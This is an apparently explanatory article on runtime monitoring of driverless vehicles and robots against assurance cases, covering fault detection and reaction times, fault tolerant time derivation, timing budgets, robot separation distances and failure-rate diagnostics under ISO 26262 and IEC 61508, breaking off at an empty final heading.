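# Runtime monitoring of autonomous vehicles and robots against an assurance case: fault detection time, reaction time and safe states

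## What an assurance case is and how fault times are measured

A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that checks a stated condition while a driverless vehicle or robot is operating, such as whether the latest sensor reading is recent enough, and raises an alarm when the condition fails. Engineers have fitted such monitors for decades. A newer proposal ties them to the machine's assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under this proposal, a computer evaluates the argument against live sensor data. A fault then shows at once as a claim that has become false, and the machine moves to a safe state sooner than it otherwise would.

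A driverless delivery vehicle might be travelling along a city road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its obstacle sensor freezes. The sensor still sends distance readings at the usual rate and in the right format, but every one is a copy of the last good reading, so a check that only detects missing readings will not catch the fault.

### The argument on paper

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a convincing, evidence-based argument that a system will do what its designers intended when people use it for a stated purpose in stated surroundings. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. John Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) traces the practice to Britain, where it followed inquiries into several petrochemical disasters. The older approach to certification requires developers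 to follow prescribed processes and submit prescribed evidence, but leaves largely unstated what the evidence is supposed to prove. A safety case states the claims and reasoning explicitly, so an assessor can challenge them.

Researchers at the University of York devised the goal structuring notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw such arguments as diagrams. A small invented case for the delivery vehicle's sensor, set out as a table, looks like this:

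| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The vehicle detects any obstacle in its path in time to brake | (top claim) |
| C1 | Context | City roads by day, up to 15 m/s | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over the sensor's range and the correctness of its readings | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The sensor window stays clean between daily inspections | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | This type of sensor can pick out any relevant obstacle at 60 m | S1 |
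| G3 | Goal | The obstacle sensor reads correctly | S1 |
| C2 | Context | "Correctly" means accurate to 0.5 m and no more than 0.1 s old | G3 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Test-track report | G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Results of fault tests on the sensor electronics | G3 |

A goal is a claim that can be true or false. A "solution" is a reference to a piece of evidence. The strategy explains how the lower claims support the upper one, and the context defines what a claim means and where it applies. C1 is a crude description of the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the designers built the vehicle. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and it applies to everything below the point where it attaches. An author who draws G2 and G3 under G1 is claiming that if both are true, G1 is true. No claim may support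 itself, even indirectly.

SCSC warns that drawing an argument in the notation does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

Real cases are far larger. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary safety case for surveillance on airport surfaces that runs to 200 pages. It also reports that companies typically write their cases as free text, because graphical notations take effort to learn. A computer cannot evaluate "the sensor reads correctly" in a paragraph of prose, so somebody first has to write the claim down separately and attach a measurable condition to it, as C2 does.

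### Faults, errors and failures

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or a whole system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true or specified one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends an intended behaviour.

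On the delivery vehicle, the fault might be a defect that stops the sensor's memory buffer from accepting new data. The error appears at the next reading, when the sensor reports 60 m to a stopped car and the true distance is 58.5 m. At 15 m/s, the error grows by another 15 m every second. The failure occurs when the vehicle no longer detects obstacles in time to brake. A monitor nearly always detects the error and has to infer the fault from it, so some delay is inherent. Intermittent faults, which ISO also covers, are even harder to detect. A component close to breaking down may freeze for half a second, recover, and freeze again an hour later.

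Danger can arise in different ways, which determine what a monitor has to look for. Random hardware faults happen when parts wear out or break, such as a cracked solder joint or a damaged memory cell. Engineers can estimate how often these faults occur, and calculated failure rates cover only these faults. Design faults, which ISO 26262 calls systematic, are present in the specification, the software or the circuit layout from the day the product ships. If the sensor's software resends the old frame whenever two interrupts collide, every vehicle in the fleet has the flaw.

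A function can work as its designers intended and still not be good enough for the situation. For example, a working sensor may get almost no return from a dark, matt object in heavy rain. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. Hazards from functions that work as intended are covered by ISO 21448, a companion standard that was still in preparation in 2018.

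Real incidents usually cross these boundaries. Rushby describes a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005 whose air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. A design assumption had made a hardware fault dangerous. On an Airbus A340 in February 2005, two engines flamed out over Europe although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The two fuel computers compared their health and the healthier one took control, although one of its known faults was that it could not put commands on the data bus. The backups did not take over because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby traces that incident to faulty requirements. In May 1997, the display system of an Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and triggered a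 reset. The check worked as designed, but the roll rate was real, and the displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from an upset.

### From the fault to the possible harm

Suppose the delivery vehicle's distance readings freeze when a stopped car is 60 m ahead. The planning software would normally brake at about 40 m, but the reported distance stays at 60 m, so the software never brakes. The sensor sends ten readings a second. A monitor compares each reading with the previous one, raises an alarm at the third exact repeat, and triggers braking at 5 m/s². These numbers are all invented but plausible.

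| Time | Event | True distance to the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Readings freeze | 60 m |
| 0.3 s | Monitor raises the alarm and braking starts | 55.5 m |
| 3.3 s | Vehicle stands still | 33 m |
| 4.0 s | Collision, had nothing intervened | 0 m |

In ISO 26262, the fault detection time interval runs from the occurrence of the fault to its detection, here 0.3 s, and the fault reaction time interval runs from detection to the safe state, here 3.0 s. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the two add up to the fault handling time interval, here 3.3 s, which must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval, here 4.0 s. The paper also notes that when designers spread a function over many components, each one adds delay. Moving the work to a central computer reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure.

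The fault tolerant time is the hardest of these to determine. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Because the definition specifies the minimum time to a possible event, four seconds is the right figure only if no nearer obstacle could plausibly be in the way. According to the same paper, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

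The detection time is different from the diagnostic test interval, which is the time between two runs of an automatic self-test. In the example, the test runs every 0.1 s but detection takes 0.3 s, because the monitor requires three repeats before it registers a fault. ISO gives the same reason, an error counter, for why detection can take longer than the test interval. Suppliers do not always keep the two terms distinct. In a safety manual for its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2023) uses "Fault Diagnostic Test Time Interval" for the longest time a safety mechanism takes to detect a fault. The name suggests the test interval, but the definition is closer to ISO's detection time. An assessor who adds up figures from several suppliers should ask each one what it measured.

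Robots and factory machines generally follow IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard from which ISO adapted its own. The corresponding term in IEC 61508 is process safety time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes its definition as the period between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the time by which protective action must be complete. Both chip makers reasonably call it similar to the fault tolerant time, but the two intervals start and end at slightly different points. The ISO interval starts at the fault, which can lie dormant before it causes any failure, and runs until the hazardous event itself, whereas the IEC interval ends at the deadline for completing the protective action.

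The time can also be measured from an event other than a component fault. In an example from Analog Devices, a robot outside a cage must stop before an approaching person can reach it. The calculation uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot's own speed, its braking time and the response time of the safety function. For faults inside the safety function itself, the worst case is a fault that appears just after a self-test has finished. So in a machine with a single protective channel, the test interval plus the reaction time must fit within the process safety time. With two channels, the test interval matters less because the second channel can still bring the machine to a safe state.

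The meaning of "safe state" also differs between standards. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) compares the definitions. In ISO 26262, a safe state is an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. That can be a stop, a slower mode, or continued driving on a backup. A minimal risk condition is narrower. It is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle brings itself to when it cannot or should not finish the trip. A vehicle that cannot reach a safe state in time may first enter what ISO calls emergency operation, a temporary mode that is acceptable only because it is short.

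### How an approved argument turns false

An assurance case is conditional. Rushby writes its logical core as

A1, …, An, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the assumptions A1 to An and the system design S, the requirement R follows. Nothing that happens on the road can spoil the derivation. What can go is an assumption. If a new cleaning contractor skips the sensor windows, A1 in the delivery vehicle's case is false, and the argument for G1 no longer supports anything, however carefully somebody checked it. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the primary source of software failure. Some come from oversights and some from circumstances nobody foresaw. Others come from what he calls software ageing, where the program stays the same while the world around it changes.

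The freeze is a slightly different case. G2 is a claim about a type of sensor, so one frozen unit is little evidence against it. G3, read as a claim about this vehicle at this moment, becomes false as soon as the buffer sticks. Approval before deployment could only have shown that G3 would be true nearly all the time. Live evaluation therefore needs claims about the present, and an assurance case written for approval may contain few of them.

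Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, summarise the traditional view that an assurance case exists to give enough confidence to approve a system for service, and that having to update it after operation implies it was invalid to begin with. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by contrast, treats a safety case as a living document that needs maintenance whenever the system, its operation or its context changes, and notes that a seemingly minor change can have a major effect on the argument.

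### From runtime certification to dynamic safety cases

Rushby's 2008 paper proposed using the assurance case to decide what to monitor. He called the result, "somewhat provocatively", runtime certification. Monitors running in service would provide part of the evidence for approval, but he said explicitly that they should not replace the usual work before deployment.

He wanted monitors at three levels. Assumption monitors check the conditions on which the argument rests. The right response to an alarm from one may be anything from a log entry to a repair, because the assumption may not matter in the present circumstances and an accident may not be near. Some assumptions cannot feasibly be monitored. On the 777, it was not feasible to check directly that no more than one accelerometer was faulty, because a system cannot always detect which of its parts are faulty, and this is what makes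 fault tolerance difficult.

Anomaly monitors check only whether the software is behaving as usual. Rushby suggested learning what is usual from the software's behaviour during testing. A model derived from the program's code would include any bug in that code, so the monitor would treat the bug as normal. An anomaly may also be a harmless situation that nobody tested, in which case it should be logged.

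Safety monitors check properties of the whole system. Rushby saw little benefit in monitoring the detailed requirements of individual software units, because critical software usually meets them, and on the A340 the requirements themselves were wrong. A monitor can detect that something bad has happened, but it can never detect that something good will fail to happen *eventually*, because there is always more time to wait. Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. For example, "the pumps will move fuel" becomes "the pumps run at least once an hour", which a monitor can easily check. For the delivery vehicle, "the sensor will update" must likewise become "the sensor delivers a new measurement every 0.1 s".

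Rushby's monitors take their conditions from the argument, which can itself stay unchanged. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed changing the argument too, with the stated goal of proactive safety management. They used an aviation example and set out principles, a lifecycle, and the elements that a formal version would need. A later paper, *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, describes the aim as re-evaluating at run time whether the safety assumptions made at design time still hold. The 2015 paper is a four-page research programme and reports no measured time savings.

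Later work has addressed what to measure. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses the term safety performance indicator for a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Violating the threshold counts as evidence against that claim. For G3, the indicator might be the number of frozen readings per thousand hours of driving. Such an indicator can show that a claim about the fleet is becoming less credible, but it will not stop an individual vehicle before it hits a car. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose a framework that links such measurements to the safety case through its underlying risk model.

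Practice lags well behind theory. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe a framework in which a monitor's alarm reopens the affected claim, but they implement only the part that comes before deployment. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that share space with people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write that practical applications "remain scarce".

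The idea that evaluating the assurance case live brings a machine to a safe state sooner therefore needs testing against a plain monitor on the same signal. The monitor that detected the frozen sensor after 0.3 s did so without an assurance case, by comparing each reading with the previous one, which takes a few lines of code. Evaluating the whole argument adds computation, possible false alarms, and the work of keeping every claim tied to live data. The test should measure whether it shortens detection or reaction time, for which faults, and how much overhead it adds.

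## Setting a deadline for each hazard

Detecting the frozen sensor within 0.3 s helps only if the vehicle can still stop in time. That depends on its speed, its brakes, the road ahead and what its designers count as harm. Designers therefore work out the available time for each hazard before looking for a monitor that is fast enough. ISO 26262 requires them to identify the fault tolerant time and divide it up, but Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, note that the standard gives very little guidance on how to do this.

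### The timing rule in IEC 61508

The cross-industry standard contains an explicit inequality. In the wording of IEC (1999), a final draft of the standard's second part, it comes to this:

diagnostic test interval + time to reach the safe state < process safety time

The safety consultancy exida identifies the rule as clause 7.4.5.4 in the second edition. It applies when a single hardware fault can disable a subsystem, the safety function depends entirely on that subsystem, and the function is in frequent or continuous use (more than one demand a year). If the subsystem can keep working after a fault, the test interval only has to be short enough for the calculated probability of failure to meet its target. The delivery vehicle has one obstacle sensor and uses it continuously, so a designer working to IEC 61508 would have to apply the rule.

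A designer may rely on the probability calculation instead of the deadline if a self-test runs more than 100 times as often as demands arrive. For a machine that has to stop for somebody once an hour on average, a test every 30 seconds qualifies, because a fault and a demand will rarely fall within the same 30 seconds. The IEC withdraws this exception where the safety function exists to prevent outputs that could lead directly to a hazardous event. The delivery vehicle, with ten tests a second, would easily meet the ratio, but its designer should keep the deadline because a speed command based on a frozen distance can lead directly to a collision.

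The inequality for the delivery vehicle should use the full detection time of 0.3 s, not the 0.1 s test interval.

### How engineers have derived the time

The deadline, on the right-hand side of the inequality, is harder to set. *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2020), from the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT, calculates how long an automated car can go without steering on a curve. When the steering motor stops, forces on the tyres straighten the wheels and the car leaves the curve in a straight line. At 100 km/h on a curve of 380 m radius, the car starts to leave its path after 0.14 s. Its front corner reaches the middle of the white line 23.6 m and 0.85 s later, so the car departs its lane 0.99 s after the fault.

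A backup that takes over at 0.98 s would act too late, because the car needs time to settle after steering resumes. The engineers allowed 0.5 s for this and subtracted it from the 0.98 s. They then checked the calculated departure times in a simulator connected to real steering hardware.

| Curve radius | Speed | Time to lane departure, calculated | Left for switching to the backup | Time to lane departure, simulated |
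|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m | 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 0.49 s | 1.08 s |
| 230 m | 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.06 s |
| 88 m | 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 0.24 s | 1.03 s |
| 15 m | 20 km/h | 0.59 s | (not calculated) | 1.23 s |

The target of 0.24 s comes from the tightest expressway curve, although the car is slowest there. The prototype's backup computes the same commands in parallel with the main unit and took over within 0.01 s, well under the target.

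The simulated times are longer than the calculated ones in every row, mainly because the calculation assumed that the wheels straighten instantly. On the 15 m curve, the car left its lane before the wheels were straight. The calculated times err on the safe side, but they can make the deadline stricter than necessary. With the simulated time, the 88 m curve would leave 0.53 s for the switch, more than twice the target.

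Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017), in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, measured the time in simulation instead of calculating it by hand. They ran a small urban vehicle through a city curve at up to 45 km/h, once without faults and then repeatedly with extra blocks in the model that corrupted the satellite position or the steering command. They varied how long each fault lasted and looked for the point at which the steering reached its limit or the vehicle strayed more than 0.655 m from its path, which is the room on each side of a 1.19 m wide vehicle in a 2.5 m lane. The worst cases were 645 ms for steering faults and 625 ms for faults in the position data. They also give 177 ms as the time for which the vehicle tolerates a permanent loss of satellite positioning, but don't explain how that fits with 625 ms. Neither figure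 is a sound basis for a requirement until that discrepancy is resolved. All three times are shorter than the roughly one second they assumed a driver would need to take over.

The choice of end point matters as much as the method. *AVFI* (2019), a fault injection tool for a simulated city, measures the time from the fault to a traffic violation, which includes both driving on the kerb and hitting a pedestrian. JTEKT chose the lane edge as its end point, but a car could drift over the line into an empty lane without harming anyone, or hit a motorcyclist riding close to the line before crossing it.

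Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) tried to make that choice explicit for trucks in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. The parties first agree on a risk threshold, which is the maximum distance they will accept a malfunction moving the truck. They then reproduce the malfunction in a vehicle test and use the equations of motion to convert the distance into a time. The method covers unintended acceleration, unintended motion, motion in the wrong direction and longer stopping distances.

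Suppose a parked truck starts to creep forward at 1 m/s² (an invented figure). If the parties accept half a metre of movement, the truck covers that distance in √(2 × 0.5 / 1) = 1.0 s. If they accept a full metre, it takes 1.4 s. For a given acceleration, the time follows from the distance, so any disagreement has to be about how far the truck may move.

Distance is a poor measure of danger in traffic, where a gap of half a metre may be harmless or fatal. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* instead uses a commercial hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from proximity, relative speed, acceleration, visibility, traffic and road conditions. The parties set a threshold score for each combination of malfunction, driving situation and type of harm. Engineers inject the fault, measure the time until the score passes the threshold, and take the shortest interval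 as the fault tolerant time. The measurement is repeatable, but people still choose the threshold. The shortest measured interval can also be longer than the true minimum, because the tests may not include the worst situation.

Designers also use judgement to decide how much of the time to leave unused. In process plants, a common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this somewhat arbitrary and calculates that it implies a response that slows by 7% a year, compounded over ten years. He would keep that figure for equipment prone to deposits or corrosion where no test data exist. He suggests 2% a year for clean sensors and valves, and 0.5% for electrical parts with no expected slowdown.

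### The delivery vehicle's deadline

With a stopped car 60 m ahead, the delivery vehicle had 4.0 s from the freeze to the collision. On a street with parked vans and a bend, it may see only 40 m ahead. The worst case is an obstacle that comes into view at that distance just as the sensor freezes. The calculation takes three lines:

- Stopping distance: 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m
- Latest start of full braking: (40 − 22.5) / 15 = 1.17 s after the freeze
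- Left for detection and decision, if brake pressure takes 0.2 s to build: 1.17 − 0.2 = 0.97 s

The calculation assumes that the vehicle brakes in a straight line and does not slow while the pressure builds. The deadline would be different for another manoeuvre.

A vehicle can avoid a collision even if it comes to a standstill after the moment when it would have hit the obstacle without braking. That moment is 40 / 15 = 2.67 s after the freeze. A vehicle that brakes fully from 1.17 s onwards stops at 4.17 s, just short of the obstacle, because it covers the last 22.5 m at a falling speed. Braking from 15 m/s takes 3.0 s, so a designer who required standstill by 2.67 s would wrongly conclude that no monitor could be fast enough.

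The ISO 26262 comparison of fault handling time with fault tolerant time has this problem whenever the designer defines the safe state as standstill. For vehicles that brake evenly, the comparison is safe but too strict, because every vehicle that passes it will stop in time but so will some that fail it. A requirement for the monitor should therefore state the latest time at which braking can start. JTEKT's engineers similarly subtracted the settling time and gave the backup its own, earlier deadline.

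The 0.97 s also has no margin in it, since the vehicle stops with its bumper at the obstacle. Small changes in the assumptions move it a long way:

| Assumption changed | Stopping distance | Latest start of full braking | Left for detection and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 m | 1.17 s | 0.97 s |
| Vehicle must stop 2 m short | 22.5 m | 1.03 s | 0.83 s |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 0.79 s | 0.59 s |
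| View of only 30 m | 22.5 m | 0.50 s | 0.30 s |
| Speed of 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 2.13 s | 1.93 s |

Brake ageing affects the deadline far less than wet roads and short sight distances, which are both limits of the operational design domain. If the brakes slowed at Dearden's 2% a year for ten years, the pressure would take 0.24 s to build instead of 0.2 s. A deadline is valid only for the speed, sight distance and grip that the designer assumed, so these belong in the assurance case as context or assumptions.

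### Dividing the time

Several steps have to fit between the freeze and full braking. A plausible budget for the vehicle, again with invented figures, might be:

| Step | Worst case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.10 s | The sensor freezes just after a good reading, so the first repeat arrives a full period later |
| Confirmation | 0.20 s | The monitor waits for two more repeats |
| Computation | 0.06 s | The monitor program runs every 0.05 s, may have just missed the reading, and needs 0.01 s to finish |
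| Communication | 0.04 s | A brake command takes 0.02 s, and one lost message costs a second attempt |
| Actuation | 0.20 s | Brake pressure builds |
| Total | 0.60 s | |

This leaves 0.57 s in reserve before the deadline of 1.17 s. On the wet road, only 0.19 s remains. Any time a computer spends evaluating the assurance case before it commands the brakes reduces that reserve.

With a view of 30 m, the chain is 0.1 s too slow. The designer could look for a faster monitor, but slowing the vehicle by 0.5 m/s, to 14.5 m/s, would be simpler. It would then cover 8.7 m during the 0.6 s and 21.0 m while braking, for a total of 29.7 m.

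Every entry in the budget has to be a worst case. The entry for sampling should be the full 0.1 s between readings, because about half of all freezes would exceed the average delay of 0.05 s. Analog Devices points out that safety engineers always add the guaranteed maxima, although engineers sometimes combine independent delays as a root mean square because the delays will seldom all be long together. It also quotes a rule from the standard for safety networks that measurements may be used only to check whether a calculated worst case is plausible.

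A published budget for a humanoid robot shows how easily a smaller number gets in. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell in which a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, stops the robot when somebody steps through. Usefully, they marked where each figure came from:

| Step | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
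| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, limit 192 ms | Measured and configured |
| Robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured |

The paper puts the worst case at about 1.1 s, but the terms add up to that only if the wireless message takes 39 ms. The paper's own upper bound for that step is 192 ms, the timeout after which the robot stops by itself if no valid message has arrived. Using the timeout gives a total of 1.27 s. When the engineers cut the connection in twelve trials, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 s to reach a stable stand, which fits the larger total better. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 0.25 m in the time between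 the two totals. The largest term, 1.0 s for stopping, is also the least certain, because it is only the longest stop measured and the true maximum depends on where the robot is in its stride.

### Robot arms: turning time into distance

A person near a robot arm may be half a metre away or five, so there is no single available time. The robot standards turn the calculation round. They take the system's delays as given and ask how far away the person must be when the robot starts to react. The formula first appeared in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. ISO (2025) has since moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace the formula from clause 5.5.4 of the old document to Annex L of the new one, which is binding. In its full form it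 reads:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_p is the protective separation distance, the least distance allowed between the person and any dangerous moving part.
- S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops: walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time).
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake: robot speed × reaction time.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
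- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 m/s. Reaction time appears in two of the terms for the required distance because both the person and the robot keep moving during it. With the robot approaching at 1 m/s, cutting the reaction time by 0.1 s shortens the required distance by (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.26 m. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* counts only half the robot's speed during braking, so cutting the stopping time by 0.1 s shortens the distance by (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.21 m.

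Whether faster fault detection shortens the distance depends on how the designer defines reaction time. Normally it runs from the person's approach to the start of braking, so detecting a frozen scanner sooner does not change it. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Application Requirements* defines system reaction time more broadly, as the worst-case time to the safe state after either an outside event or a fault within the system. Under that definition, faster fault detection shortens the distance only if the worst-case time is longer for a fault than for an outside event.

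Published examples differ widely, mostly because of stopping time. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.43 s needs 0.85 m for the person's movement alone. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 m for a UR10e arm, leaving out the reach C and the uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation uses a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. An assessor should query the stopping distance, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm. With that value, the separation distance would be 0.436 m.

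When cameras and neural networks locate the person, reaction time can dominate. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured it by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow to its permitted speed. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera captured an image, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice. The fastest of four methods needed up to 305 ms, which adds 0.49 m to the separation distance. The slowest, which labels individual body parts in the image, needed up to 812 ms, which adds 1.30 m. Its depth error was 0.15 m, compared with 0.40 m for drawing a box around the person, but its delay adds 0.71 m more to the separation distance than the box method's. These are the longest delays observed in five-minute measurements, and a certified system would need a guaranteed limit.

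## Working out what calculated failure rates already cover

Before adding a runtime monitor to meet a deadline, a designer needs to know what the existing diagnostics already do. Safety documents mostly account for these diagnostics in a failure rate, measured in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one expected failure per billion hours of operation. The rate is easy to misread because it depends on diagnostics that have to work within a deadline but doesn't include a detection time.

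### From a handbook to an hourly figure

The calculation starts with a base failure rate for each part, which comes from the supplier or a handbook. Engineers produce a handbook by fitting curves to field failure records and publishing a constant rate for each type of part, with factors to adjust it. In the American military handbook, from which most others derive, the formula for a transistor multiplies the base rate by factors for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015, *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*). An invented example for the delivery vehicle's obstacle sensor is 50 FIT × 1.6 for heat × 2.5 for road use = 200 FIT.

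Engineers then carry out a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). They list the ways in which the part can fail, decide which are dangerous, and estimate what share of each the built-in diagnostics will detect. Suppose that half of the sensor's failures only make it report obstacles that are not there, so the vehicle stops unnecessarily. The other 100 FIT are dangerous:

| Dangerous failure | Rate | Built-in diagnostic | Share detected | Left undetected |
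|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings stop | 50 FIT | Timeout | 98% | 1 FIT |
| Readings out of range | 20 FIT | Range check | 95% | 1 FIT |
| Readings freeze | 20 FIT | Comparison with the previous reading | 90% | 2 FIT |
| Readings drift | 10 FIT | Check against a known wall at the depot | 40% | 6 FIT |
| Total | 100 FIT | | 90% | 10 FIT |

The 90% in the bottom row is the diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that the diagnostics detect. The undetected rate is (1 − 0.90) × 100 = 10 FIT. The comparison misses some freezes because a later stage in the electronics may add noise to the stuck value, so successive readings differ.

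Coverage figures are often estimates too. In *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, Das and Taylor (2016) work through a power steering system in which software checks whether the motor current is plausible. They took their 90% coverage figure for this check from an annex to ISO 26262.

Suppliers publish the results for their own parts. For one of its automotive chips, Texas Instruments (2021) gives a raw rate of 19.31 FIT, of which 19.08 FIT is relevant to safety and 3.67 FIT remains after diagnostics. Permanent faults in the silicon account for 2.49 FIT of that 3.67. The package has a higher raw rate than the silicon but contributes less to what remains, because the diagnostics cover it much better.

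### The targets

Both standards set stricter limits for more serious risks. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table combines the ISO targets that Das and Taylor list with the IEC bands for functions in frequent or continuous use, which Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, reproduces:

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed |
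|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target |
| ASIL B | Below 100 FIT (recommended) |
| ASIL C | Below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | Below 10 FIT |
| SIL 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 FIT |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 FIT |
| SIL 3 | 10 to 100 FIT |
| SIL 4 | 1 to 10 FIT |

An assessor should take these limits from the standards themselves. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) gives 10 FIT as the limit for SIL 3, a tenth of the IEC figure.

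The ISO target is an average over the operating life, and it applies to everything that could cause a given hazard. At 10 FIT, the sensor alone would miss the ASIL D target, even without counting the computer or the brakes.

ISO 26262 also sets targets for the proportion of the safety-related failure rate that does not lead directly to the hazard. This proportion, called the single-point fault metric, must be at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. The Texas Instruments chip reaches 80.75%, so it misses the ASIL B target even though its 3.67 FIT is well below the ASIL D limit. A car maker using the chip could still meet the targets for the complete system by adding checks outside the chip.

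IEC 61508 limits the safety integrity level (SIL) a design can reach according to how many faults it can survive. Lundteigen compares this limit to "brake pads" on engineers' trust in their calculations, because optimistic failure rates lead to designs that are too simple. The delivery vehicle's sensor contains a processor and software, and 95% of its failures are safe or detected. In the table Lundteigen reproduces, a single device of this kind can reach SIL 2 at most, although 10 FIT falls in the SIL 3 band. SIL 3 would require a second sensor.

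### How often, but not how soon

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 delivery vehicles for 3,000 hours a year each. That is 30 million hours a year in total, so the operator should expect three dangerous sensor failures a year, and should expect the diagnostics to miss one about every three years. The calculation does not show which vehicle will have the missed failure or how far it will drive before anyone notices.

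Detection time affects the calculated failure rate only by being within the time limit or over it. Köhler and Bertsche explain in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses* that, under ISO 26262, a diagnostic gets no credit if the fault handling time is longer than the fault tolerant time. The delivery vehicle with a 40 m view has 0.97 s for detection and decision. The comparison of successive readings raises its alarm within 0.3 s, but a monitor that took 0.8 s in all would get the same credit, and the sensor would still have 10 FIT undetected. A monitor that took 1.0 s would get no credit, so the 18 FIT of freezes that it detects would count as undetected, for a total of 28 FIT.

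Live evaluation of an assurance case cannot find faults "faster than a calculated failure rate", because the rate is a frequency and does not detect faults. The fair baseline is the built-in diagnostic on which the coverage figure is based, with its own test interval. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), a reprint of the IEC's catalogue of techniques, lists dozens of such diagnostics, including comparators, watchdog timers, memory tests and reference sensors. For the frozen sensor, the baseline is 0.3 s.

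The calculated rate can also understate how useful a diagnostic is. The 20 FIT excludes freezes caused by a design fault, such as software that resends old frames, but the comparison still detects them. A new monitor can therefore be useful even if it hardly changes the calculated rate, especially when it checks for an effect that many different faults can produce.

### Faults that wait for a test

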